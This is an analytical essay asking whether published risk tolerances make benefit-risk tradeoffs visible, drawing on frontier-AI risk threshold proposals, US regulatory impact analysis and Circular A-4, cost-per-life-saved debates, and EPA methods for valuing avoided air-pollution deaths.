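# Do Explicit Risk Numbers Make the Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs of AI Deployment Visible?

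## What a risk number shows about a benefit-risk tradeoff, and what it leaves out

A risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold or risk limit, is a stated limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Regulators of aircraft, ships, rockets and nuclear plants have long used such limits. Since 2023, officials and researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer that releases one of these systems, or a government that permits the release, accepts some chance of serious harm in return for some benefit. The harm might be a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or help to a terrorist who wants a biological weapon. People disagree about whether publishing a risk number makes this tradeoff visible or leaves it hidden in an unpublished estimate of the benefits.

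A risk estimate is a judgment or calculation of how likely and how severe a harm is, and a risk manager compares it with the tolerance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a tolerance from American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The estimate is the probability that engineers calculate for a particular aircraft.

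AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk numbers. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon, and it doesn't specify how probable harm is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed current practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found that developers usually use these thresholds to decide which risks to accept. Some months later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described the thresholds as still largely qualitative or capability-based, and cited "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon as a phrase too loose to enforce consistently.

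The last term, the value of a statistical life, converts deaths into money. It is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. This figure is not the value of any particular person's life.

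### The case for a number, and the objections

Koessler and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that companies already accept risk. A company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, whether or not anyone there has written the figure down. Once a company has built a model and wants to sell it, it has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes such motivated reasoning harder. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately might tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other.

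Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. Risk tiers are bands of expected harm, each with its own safeguards. According to the memo, they show the public what level of risk society is accepting from AI, and defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept".

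For Koessler and colleagues, "risk" covers only harm. Benefits affect where the risk limit is set, and a greater expected benefit can justify a looser limit. Safety guidance often holds that no benefit can excuse a risk above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as a rule for applying the limit, since whoever sets it should always take benefits into account. By the time the public sees the number, it already includes a judgment about benefits.

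The way regulators choose their numbers adds to the problem. Koessler and colleagues found three methods: looking at the risks people already run in ordinary life, copying other industries, and cost-benefit analysis. Most regulators appear to have copied, which may be why so many of them share a limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. A copied limit is based on a judgment about the benefits of a different industry. Few regulators did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping is the exception, but even there regulators took their target ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to stand in for the benefit to society. Revenue also looks like a weak measure of AI's benefits, because much of the good the technology might do, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never show up in a developer's revenue.

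Koessler and colleagues also discuss objections to their own proposal, the most serious of which is about the reliability of the estimates. AI has produced few incidents from which to calculate frequencies, and the worst outcomes are rare and may include kinds nobody has thought of. Developers know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither has all the relevant information. Companies also have an incentive to estimate low when a high estimate could block a release, and the estimates are subjective enough to make this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split a scenario into stages (for a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and give each stage to a different assessor. The proposal also requires value judgments on which people will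 disagree, such as how much a life or the interests of future generations are worth, and how much caution deep uncertainty calls for. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly every time they release a model, which is fair but doesn't bring agreement any closer.

They conclude that tolerances should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping developers decide where to put capability thresholds. They allow that a company might learn that one of its thresholds does not keep risk to an acceptable level, and still leave it unchanged because the capability brings substantial benefits. An outsider who had only the risk number would not know that the company had overridden it for the sake of those benefits.

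The Oxford experts ran into the same difficulty. They agreed that risk managers should weigh benefits, since keeping a safe system off the market also does harm, but they judged benefits still too hard to estimate for a reasonable comparison. Productivity gains are diffuse and hard to trace to one system. Nobody can predict how likely a given model is to help cure a cancer, and it is unclear how to weigh a rise in national income against expected deaths from a terrorist attack. Caputo and colleagues recommend that the standard for risk tiers cover only risk and harm until benefits can be measured better. So the proposal with the strongest claim to transparency would, for now, publish the risks of a system but not its benefits.

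### What an outsider can infer

A little algebra shows how much the published side gives away. Suppose a decision-maker accepts an activity when its benefit B is greater than its expected loss, meaning the probability of disaster p multiplied by the loss L that the disaster would cause:

B > p × L

Suppose the decision-maker announces a tolerance, p*, the highest probability at which the activity may go ahead. Anyone who would go ahead even at p* must judge B to be at least p* × L, which is the implied minimum benefit.

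A published risk limit p* implies only a minimum benefit, p* × L, where L is the loss if the harm occurs. The decision-maker's estimate of the benefit, B, equals that minimum if the limit was set exactly at the break-even point, but an outsider cannot tell whether it was. Limits are often set lower because a regulator wants a margin of safety, safeguards are cheap, or somebody copied the figure. The same published limit could therefore reflect an estimate of B equal to the minimum or ten thousand times higher. Calculating the minimum also requires L. A capability threshold specifies neither a probability nor a loss, so it implies no minimum benefit.

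An older and more basic objection to reading much into a tolerance is that people accept options, not risks, as Fischhoff and others (1981) argued in *Acceptable risk*. Fischhoff (1994), in a later article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, used driving as an example. A driver who sets off has accepted the trip, with its risks as one of the consequences. The same driver may take on more risk to pass a slow car, or postpone the trip home until well after the bars have closed if waiting is little trouble. No single level of risk is "acceptable" to this driver, and Fischhoff thought the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided.

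In algebra, the driver compares two options. If the new option has benefit B1 and probability of disaster p1, and the best alternative has B0 and p0, the new one wins when

B1 − B0 > (p1 − p0) × L

The benefit side of the tradeoff counts only the advantage over the alternative, which can be far smaller than the total benefit. A developer that cites curing diseases has to show how much sooner or better its system would do so than a safer or later one. The risk side counts marginal risk, which is the risk one system adds to that already posed by other available systems. Developers measure it against different baselines, namely human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, each increase can look small while the total risk rises unnoticed.

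Fischhoff also criticized standards that leave out benefits. A regulation might set a one-in-a-million limit on the risk to a person who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. That limit may reflect some notion of benefit, but unless the regulation mentions it, nobody can evaluate the tradeoff, and such standards "seem to deny the existence of tradeoffs". They treat a middle-aged worker who chose a cheap house by the gate to avoid the commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Fischhoff's own test required a technology's benefits to outweigh its risks for every member of society. The inequality above cannot be used to test this, because B and L are sums over everybody, and a large B may consist mostly of benefits to people who bear little of the risk.

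### A worked example

If the tolerated risk of an event that would kill one million people is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected deaths are 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 10 a year. At an illustrative $13 million per statistical life, the implied minimum benefit is $130 million a year, which a single successful product could provide.

If the tolerance stays the same but the event would kill all 8 billion people alive, expected deaths rise to 80,000 a year and the implied minimum benefit rises 8,000-fold, to $1.04 trillion a year. A developer that published "1 in 100,000 a year" without the severity would have told its readers almost nothing about the tradeoff.

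The scope of the limit matters nearly as much. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion looks at one company at a time. If five developers each took on the one-million-death risk up to the same tolerance, the expected deaths would be about 50 a year and the implied minimum benefit would be $650 million. Underestimating the risk also makes the minimum benefit look too small. If a developer estimates a true risk of 1 in 100,000 as 1 in a million and publishes only the estimate, the minimum benefit appears to be $13 million a year when it is actually $130 million.

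Real limits vary so widely that the floors they imply are hard to believe. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities treated a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. At $13 million a life, the British limit implies a floor of $1.3 million a year and the Swiss limit a floor of $13 a year, which is surely less than Swiss tunnels are worth. The gap might come from differences in the benefits, in the cost of making each activity safer, or in how each country feels about large accidents, and an outsider cannot tell which from the limits alone.

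The trillion-dollar figure deserves more suspicion than the others. It assumes that each of 8 billion people would pay $130 a year to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, for a total of $1.04 trillion. Each person's risk is within the range for which economists built the value of a statistical life, but the total is unreliable. Willingness to pay depends on income, and most of the world could not pay at the rate that a $13 million value implies, which lowers the figure. Other considerations raise it, probably by much more. People who put a price on a small risk to themselves assume that their families, their countries and later generations will carry on without them. An event that kills everyone removes all of that, and the people who would have lived afterwards have no say in the price. The loss itself, at $13 million for each of 8 billion people, comes to $104 quadrillion, which no one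 could pay or receive because it is roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

Some regulators do not treat one large disaster as equivalent to several small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, but one in a billion for an accident with 1,000. The permitted probability falls ten-thousandfold when the deaths rise a hundredfold. This suggests that the Dutch count the thousandth death in a single accident as worse than the first. Someone who valued every death equally would instead infer, less plausibly, that they expect less benefit from a plant that might kill more people. L therefore includes a value judgment about how to weigh deaths, and changing that judgment changes the floor.

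### When "benefit" means risk avoided

Government documents reverse the labels in this inequality. In a regulatory impact analysis, an agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule, not of the technology. The "benefit" of a safety rule is therefore the harm it prevents. Its "cost" includes the expense of compliance and the forgone benefits, which are the good the technology would have done if the rule had not restricted or delayed it.

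Suppose a rule cuts the annual probability of the million-death event from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. It prevents 10 expected deaths a year, so the agency would record a benefit of $130 million. If the rule also delayed a technology worth $500 million a year, the forgone benefit would exceed the recorded one and the rule would fail the test. If the agency left out the forgone benefit and compliance cost $50 million, the rule would pass easily. The technology's benefits can still decide the result, as before, but they now count as forgone benefits, which are easier to overlook.

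American law has at times deliberately kept risks and benefits apart. Fischhoff contrasted an executive order that required cost-benefit analysis of significant federal regulations with a court decision on vinyl chloride emissions that barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost or feasibility when it set an acceptable level of risk. The EPA surveyed the risks Americans face and the limits other bodies had set, and reported that "no fixed level of risk" was acceptable in all cases. It listed "the advantages of the activity" among the factors bearing on the judgment.

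Flood defenses, nuclear plants, virus research and AI systems differ in almost everything except the form of the exchange, so the same four questions can go to whoever made the decision:

1. What risk did they state? A probability with a severity and a period attached allows a calculation of expected loss; a capability threshold or a word such as "low" does not.
2. What benefit did they state, for whom, and compared with what alternative?
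3. Could an outsider with the published material redo the comparison and see which assumption decides it?
4. Did disclosure expose the reasons for the decision, or change the decision, or did the figures appear after the choice and leave it where it was?

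## US regulatory impact analysis since 1981

Since 1981, American presidents have required federal agencies to compare costs and benefits in writing before issuing an expensive rule. Agencies have published these tradeoffs for four decades, and outsiders have tried several times to determine whether publishing them made any difference.

The requirement began as a response to inflation. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favors strong regulation, President Ford made agencies attach an "Inflation Impact Statement" to major proposals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules, decided that the best way to judge a rule's effect on inflation was to compare its costs and benefits with those of its alternatives. President Carter expanded the program. In February 1981, President Reagan's Executive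 Order 12291 barred agencies, where the law allowed, from acting unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs.

President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with *Executive Order 12866*, which is still in force. It requires a reasoned determination that "the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". Because Reagan's order had said "outweigh" instead of "justify", the new wording lets an agency adopt a rule whose dollar costs exceed its dollar benefits, provided it can explain what those figures leave out. Costs and benefits include effects that are hard to quantify, and agencies may count fairness and the distribution of gains and losses. The order does not override statutes, so an agency must still ignore cost where Congress has told it to.

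### What an agency has to publish

The full analysis applies mainly to rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews these rules before agencies publish them. According to *Executive Order 12866*, a summary by the federal Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the agency must assess each rule's benefits and costs, quantify them as far as feasible, and do the same for reasonable alternatives. It must also tell the public which substantive changes OIRA asked for.

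OMB's Circular A-4 explains how to do the analysis, and OMB's short primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, lists the steps in order. To illustrate the steps, suppose an agency wants to limit workers' exposure to a solvent that causes cancer.

The agency first states the problem and why the market or existing law hasn't solved it. It then defines the baseline, meaning the world without the rule. If some factories are already switching to a safer solvent, the agency can't count the lives this will save as a benefit of the rule. In this example, each further year of exposure would still cause 20 deaths, on average 30 years later.

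Next, the agency picks a time horizon and a range of alternatives. A mild limit would cost $50 million a year and prevent 10 of the 20 deaths. A strict limit would cost $150 million and prevent 15. At the illustrative $13 million per statistical life used earlier, the mild limit has benefits of $130 million and the strict one $195 million. Benefits exceed costs for both, but the net benefit is $80 million for the mild limit and only $45 million for the strict one, because the strict limit costs an extra $100 million to prevent five more deaths, or $20 million each. If the agency published only the strict limit, it could truthfully report that benefits exceeded costs, but readers would not learn that a better option existed.

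The agency then discounts future effects, counting them for less than present ones. Factories pay for the solvent rule now, while the deaths it prevents would occur 30 years from now. The table shows how discounting affects the mild limit.

| Discount rate | Present value of the $130 million benefit | Net benefit after $50 million in costs | Cost per discounted death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
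| 0% | $130.0 million | +$80.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 2% | $71.8 million | +$21.8 million | $9.1 million |
| 3% | $53.6 million | +$3.6 million | $12.1 million |
| 7% | $17.1 million | −$32.9 million | $38.1 million |
| 10% | $7.5 million | −$42.5 million | $87.2 million |

The factories, the solvent and the workers are the same in every row. Under the current version of Circular A-4, agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, so the agency would publish one result in favor of the rule and one against it.

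Agencies cannot put a money value on every effect. If the solvent also damages nerves but nobody knows how many workers it harms, the agency must describe that harm in words. It may also run a break-even analysis, which in this case would show that preventing the nerve damage has to be worth about $33 million a year for the rule's benefits to cover its costs at a 7% discount rate. OMB acknowledged in its *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) that when important effects lack a money value, the option with the greatest monetized net benefits may not be the best one for society.

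In the last step, agencies assess uncertainty. They report ranges, test how the estimates change under different assumptions, and, for rules with effects above $1 billion a year, estimate a formal probability distribution. They then summarize the main estimates in a table called an accounting statement.

On paper, a regulatory impact analysis gives an outsider far more than a risk tolerance does, because it sets out the harm, the cost of preventing it, the alternatives and the assumptions. OMB's primer, quoted in Dudley (2023), describes the analysis as having "an important democratic function" because it promotes accountability and transparency. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, made openness about assumptions one of her main demands when OMB began rewriting the guidance.

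### The 2023 revision and its revocation

The first Circular A-4 dates from September 2003, and the Biden administration published a draft replacement in April 2023. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 91-page draft with the original section by section and found new or expanded guidance on topics including scope, alternatives, distribution, uncertainty and discount rates. OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023. In its response to public comments, OMB (2023) defended careful analysis, arguing in part that it helps the public and the other branches of government understand what rules do.

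Three of the changes could alter a rule's result even if the facts stayed the same. First, the new Circular replaced the 2003 discount rates of 3% and 7%, which the American Action Forum describes in *Comments for the Record*, with a rate of 2%. At 2%, the solvent rule's benefits exceed its costs by nearly $22 million a year. Second, the new Circular gave agencies more room to count effects abroad, whereas the old one had told them to concentrate on effects on people in the United States. Third, it allowed agencies to weight a dollar more heavily when it went to a poor person than to a rich one.

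OMB had asked outside experts to review the draft. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* lists the topics on which OMB invited their comments, which were the discount rate, distribution, geographic scope, baselines, unquantified impacts and uncertainty. The article's subtitle, *An Ignored Consensus*, indicates its view that OMB disregarded advice on which the reviewers agreed. In *Comments on OMB Circular A-4*, Robinson (2024) complained that commenters had argued over the wording of the guidance and rarely mentioned the data, tools and skills that an agency needs to follow it.

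The 2023 Circular was in force too briefly for anyone to learn much from it. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 version, in Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February in memorandum M-25-15. As of July 2026, OMB's online list of memoranda showed no later change to the Circular, so the 2003 version now applies.

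Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision. *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, describes this as a loss for public participation as well as for the guidance. Biden's order had raised the threshold for the fullest analysis to $200 million. Its revocation restored the $100 million threshold, which appears in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (July 2026), a list of pending rules. Another order, signed in February 2025, brought independent agencies under White House review for the first time.

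Two administrations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same solvent rule, even if each followed its own guidance exactly. This supports disclosure in one way, because anyone with the document can find the discount rate and recalculate with a different one. The published net benefit also depends partly on which administration is in office.

### Whether agencies complied

In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley reviewed 74 EPA analyses from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations. They checked each one for basic contents, such as whether it gave net benefits and considered alternatives. They found no figure for net benefits in 69% of the analyses. Quality varied widely, and they saw no clear trend over time.

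The sample ends in 1999, before Circular A-4 existed, so it can't show how well the Circular works. Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin studied later rules in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* (2012). Trained reviewers scored each major rule proposed in 2008 from 0 to 5 on twelve criteria, which covered how open the document was, how good the analysis was and whether the agency appeared to have used it. The 45 rules averaged about 27 points out of 60. Ellig, McLaughlin and John Morrall extended the scoring to 2009 and 2010 in *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2013). Scores stayed low under both Bush and Obama, and they were lowest for budget rules, which set how the government spends or collects money.

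In that later study, agencies with a conservative reputation tended to produce better analysis under Obama, and those with a liberal reputation tended to do better under Bush. One possible reading is that agencies take more care with their analysis when they expect the White House to be skeptical than when they expect it to be sympathetic. If so, they write it as much to satisfy the White House as to inform the public.

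Scoring an analysis for stating a net benefit doesn't test whether the figure is right, and a rule with a thin analysis may still be a good rule. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which ran the scoring project, generally favors less regulation. But the criteria come largely from the executive order and the Circular, and the basic omissions that Hahn and Dudley counted are easy to check.

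Congress requires OMB to report, "to the extent feasible", the total annual costs and benefits of federal rules, including effects it can't quantify (OMB 2004, draft report). In its report on fiscal year 2010, OMB counted 66 major rules and found monetary estimates of both costs and benefits for 18 of them. The totals in these reports therefore come from a minority of major rules.

Much of the gap is innocent, because many major rules are transfer rules, which move money from one group to another, as when the government changes what Medicare pays hospitals. A transfer is neither a cost nor a benefit to society as a whole, so there is little for the usual method to measure. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want such rules exempted altogether. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, which Speck (2026) published as an extract, they argue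 that the required analysis ignores "the distributional and fiscal goals that motivate them". An analysis that leaves out those goals can't show the tradeoff behind a rule.

The gap in environmental rules is harder to excuse, because the EPA had put a good deal of work into the numbers. For *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), Amy Sinden read the analyses for 45 major EPA rules issued between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the EPA lacked the data to quantify at least one whole category of benefits that it called important, significant or substantial, and so left that category out of its money total. Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits, since companies know what a filter costs, so comparing only the two totals tends to make rules look worse than they are.

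Sinden's finding matters for any proposal that relies on a bottom line, because readers will take a net benefit of minus $33 million as a verdict. In four out of five of these cases, the document also contained a paragraph explaining that something important was missing, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the missing part was worth $1 million or $1 billion. The Oxford experts ran into the same problem with AI, except that they had trouble measuring the benefits of the technology, while in these analyses the benefits of the restriction are hard to measure.

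### What the numbers exposed

Despite the gaps, outsiders used agencies' figures to find patterns that no agency had announced. In *Cancer Risk Management*, Curtis Travis and colleagues (1987) examined 132 federal decisions on whether to regulate a cancer-causing substance and looked for the risk levels at which agencies acted. Agencies always acted when an exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer was above about 4 in 1,000. They never acted when the risk was below about 1 in 10,000 for a substance that reached only a small population, or below about 1 in a million for one that reached the whole country. Between these levels, agencies regulated when it cost less than about $2 million to save a life and declined when it cost more.

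Travis and colleagues inferred these unpublished limits from the decisions themselves, whereas the usual inference is from a stated tolerance to an implied benefit. They could do this because they had many comparable decisions, each with a risk estimate and most with a cost. The method would not work for a single decision, however well documented.

In *A Review of the Record* (1986), Morrall, then an economist at OMB, listed 44 proposed, final and rejected rules by cost per life saved. The cheapest, which included a rule on car steering columns, came to about $100,000 per life in 1984 dollars, and the most expensive, a limit on workplace formaldehyde, came to $72 billion. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared 587 measures, including medical treatments as well as regulations. They used cost per year of life saved,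 which gives more weight to saving a child than to saving someone very old. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, $19,000 for medical care and $2.8 million for control of toxic substances.

Travis and colleagues found a fairly consistent cutoff at $2 million per life saved, while Morrall found costs in the billions. One reason for the difference is that agencies acted on very high individual risks whatever the cost. Suppose 100 workers each face a lifetime risk of 5 in 1,000. That risk is high enough for the agency to act, but without a rule the expected number of deaths is only 0.5. If the controls cost $50 million and remove the whole risk, the cost is $100 million per death prevented. A limit on individual risk can therefore require controls that a limit on cost per life saved would rule out, even if both limits seem reasonable.

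Members of Congress who wanted to rein in the agencies quickly began citing tables like Morrall's. They also cited figures like Tengs and John Graham's 1996 estimate that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year for the same money if it moved spending from the most expensive measures to the cheapest.

### Heinzerling's objection and the replies

Lisa Heinzerling's *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) criticized Morrall's table. Several of the most expensive rules in the table had never taken effect, so they were no evidence of what regulation costs the country. Morrall had also replaced some of the agencies' estimates of lives saved with his own lower ones, and he had discounted future lives at 10% a year, which greatly raises the cost per life saved for slow diseases such as cancer. When Heinzerling used the agencies' estimates and did not discount lives, most of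 the extreme figures fell to amounts that few people would call extravagant. She later criticized the Tengs data on similar grounds, because many of its toxin controls were proposals that nobody had adopted.

Her point about discounting is partly ethical. A 10% rate counts a death in 30 years as about one-seventeenth of a death today. People discount money because it can be invested and grow, which isn't true of lives. In her view, Morrall had therefore put a contested moral judgment into a column that readers took for accounting.

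Economists answer that if money is discounted but lives are not, postponing a life-saving program always looks better than starting it. Suppose a program costs $100 million and will save 10 lives whenever it starts. If the government waits a year and invests the money at 7%, it needs to set aside only about $93.5 million today to save the same 10 lives. The same reasoning applies again the next year, so the program never starts. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described this puzzle in 1983. It doesn't prove that 10% is the right rate, since a lower rate would also avoid the puzzle as long as lives and money are discounted alike.

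Morrall replied in *Saving Lives* (2003) with a new table that included only final rules, 76 in all. The cost per life saved still varied greatly, and safety rules generally cost much less per life than rules about cancer.

Discounting alone cannot explain most of the spread in Morrall's first table. At 10%, a 30-year delay multiplies the cost per life by about 17, and a 40-year delay by about 45, but the table's highest figure was 720,000 times its lowest. Heinzerling's other objections, to the unadopted rules and the revised risk estimates, mainly affect the highest figures. Her criticism seems right about the most sensational figures and about anyone who cited them as the actual cost of regulation. It does less to weaken the more modest claim that agencies spend very different amounts to save a life.

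Different amounts aren't necessarily a mistake, either. Congress wrote the statutes separately, and some of them forbid an agency to weigh cost. People may also reasonably care more about a risk that an employer imposes than about one they take themselves, as Fischhoff's example of the house by the factory gate suggests. A league table is easy to read because it leaves all of this out, so it shows that the government pays more in one place than in another but not whether it has a good reason.

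### Whether agencies chose differently

So disclosure made tradeoffs at least roughly comparable across rules, but there is less evidence that it changed agencies' decisions. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that the analysis had much effect. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of studying the question. Nobody can observe the rule an agency would have issued without an analysis. If officials drop a bad idea after seeing the first estimates, it never reaches the published record, which then understates the effect of the analysis.

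Most of the studies that do find an effect examine EPA decisions. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, by Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1992), covers the agency's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban particular uses of cancer-causing pesticides. A ban was more likely when the risk was higher and less likely when the benefit to farmers was larger, as one would expect if the agency was weighing the two. Comments from growers and environmental groups also affected the odds. The decisions implied a value of $35 million for preventing one cancer case among the workers who applied the pesticides, a figure the researchers thought some readers would find high.

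This is good evidence that an agency can weigh risks and benefits consistently, but weaker evidence that publication causes it to, because the pesticide law required the EPA to balance the two. *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper 1996) reports signs that the agency also considered cost when it limited toxic air pollutants, until the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling restricted the practice. In both cases, what the law permitted seems to have mattered more than publication.

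The best-known case of analysis changing a decision is leaded gasoline. Early in the Reagan administration, the EPA was considering whether to relax its limits on lead. Its economists then estimated that the benefits of tightening them instead, including less harm to children and lower car maintenance costs, would be many times larger than the costs to refiners. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. Richard Morgenstern's *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) includes this among twelve case studies and concludes that the analysis improved every rule in some way. That probably overstates the general effect, because several contributors had worked at the agency, and an editor who wants to show the value of analysis has little reason to choose rules it didn't affect.

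Lead was also an unusually easy case. The calculation favored a stricter rule by a wide margin, the law allowed the EPA to act on it, and the economists finished before the agency had committed to a decision. Often at least one of these conditions is missing, and for many air pollution standards it is the legal one. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that cost-benefit analyses "stand quite apart" from the EPA's main work under the Clean Air Act, in which Congress listed the factors the agency may use and largely excluded money values for health. For that reason, the article considers the EPA's January 2026 decision to stop putting a money value on some health benefits less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Its argument also implies that the published tradeoff was never the actual reason for those rules.

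Some officials have tried to tie the analysis more directly to the decision. In April 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a rule on its own procedures, described in National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Staff must either prepare a cost-benefit analysis or explain why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. If the costs exceed the benefits, they must explain why the rule is warranted anyway. The department can still go ahead, but it has to give a written reason, which the cost and benefit figures alone would not provide.

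Executive Order 14192 goes further by setting binding numerical limits. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the White House (2025) requires agencies to give their best approximation of the total costs or savings of every rule they add or remove. For fiscal year 2025, the order also required the combined cost of new rules, net of repeals, to be well below zero. These limits apply only to costs. If a rule costs $50 million and prevents $130 million of harm, the agency must still offset the $50 million with savings elsewhere, and the prevented harm doesn't count toward the offset.

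## How the EPA priced lives saved from air pollution, and why it stopped

An agency under an order that budgets only for costs can still publish the dollar value of the harm a rule prevents beside the rule's cost. In January 2026 the EPA stopped publishing that value for fine particles and ozone. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are no more than 2.5 micrometers across, come largely from burning fuel, and raise the risk of heart attacks and early death. According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026), preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades.

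### From a microgram to a dollar figure

The EPA's method starts with air and ends with money. Analysts estimate how far a rule would lower the concentration of particles that people breathe. They then apply a formula that in its usual form reads:

avoided deaths = baseline death rate × population × (1 − e^(−β × Δx))

Here Δx is the fall in concentration, in micrograms per cubic meter of air. The concentration-response coefficient, β, measures how steeply the death rate rises with each extra microgram. It comes from studies that follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places.

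In a hypothetical city of one million adults, 10 in every 1,000 die each year, or 10,000 people. A rule lowers PM2.5 there by one microgram. With a β of 0.006, the death rate falls by about 0.6%, so the formula gives about 60 avoided deaths a year. EPA (2024) used $12.8 million as the value of a statistical life, the average of 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. Multiplying the two gives a benefit of about $768 million a year.

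If β is 0.012, the benefit roughly doubles, from $768 million to $1.5 billion. The EPA also assumes that 30% of the avoided deaths come in the first year, 50% over the next five years and 20% over the following fifteen. Discounting for that delay cuts the $768 million to about $710 million at a 2% discount rate and about $610 million at 7%.

### Two fights over the price of a life

Most of the 60 people in the example would be old, since old people have the highest baseline death rate. In 2002 the EPA analyzed Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's proposed law on power plant pollution. Alongside its main calculation, it included an alternative that valued an avoided death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70. The 37% reduction for people over 70 came from a British survey of what people of different ages would pay for safety. If 45 of the 60 people were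 over 70, the same reduction would lower the city's benefit from $768 million to about $555 million.

Environmental groups and advocates for older people found the adjustment in the published analysis and attacked it as a "senior discount". In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA, said the agency would not use it. John Graham, Tengs's coauthor on the cost of saving lives, headed OIRA by then and also told agencies to drop the 37% adjustment. The protest changed the method, but Congress never passed Clear Skies, so nobody can tell whether the new method would have changed a pollution limit. The protest also left open whether a death at 85 should count the same as a death at 25. In a count of life-years, like the one Tengs and colleagues used, the death at 25 counts for more.

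The second dispute began in July 2008, when the Associated Press compared EPA analyses from different years and reported that the agency's value of a statistical life had fallen to $6.9 million, nearly $1 million less in constant dollars than five years earlier. The EPA's air office had lowered the figure in 2004 and then skipped an adjustment for inflation in 2008. Senator Barbara Boxer promised a bill to reverse the cut. In its 2010 guidelines, the EPA recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for the whole agency, based on the same 26 studies as the $12.8 million figure. The news story may have hastened the return to a higher value, but the agency was already reviewing its guidance.

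In both disputes, people with no access to the EPA's internal work could identify a specific number, say what was wrong with it and ask for a different one. This is good evidence that publishing a number opens the tradeoff to challenge, though the process can be slow. In the 2008 case, the lower price had been in public documents for about four years before it drew much attention outside the field, because a reader of one analysis had no reason to suspect that an earlier one used a higher figure.

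### The 2024 proposal for gas turbines

Later disputes were about which benefits to count. Hubbell and Krupnick write that during the first Trump administration, the EPA left the benefits of reducing particles out of its net-benefit calculation for a mercury rule, reasoning that they were a side effect of the rule and not its purpose. The Biden administration went back to counting such side benefits, and did so in November 2024 when it proposed tighter limits on new gas-burning turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles.

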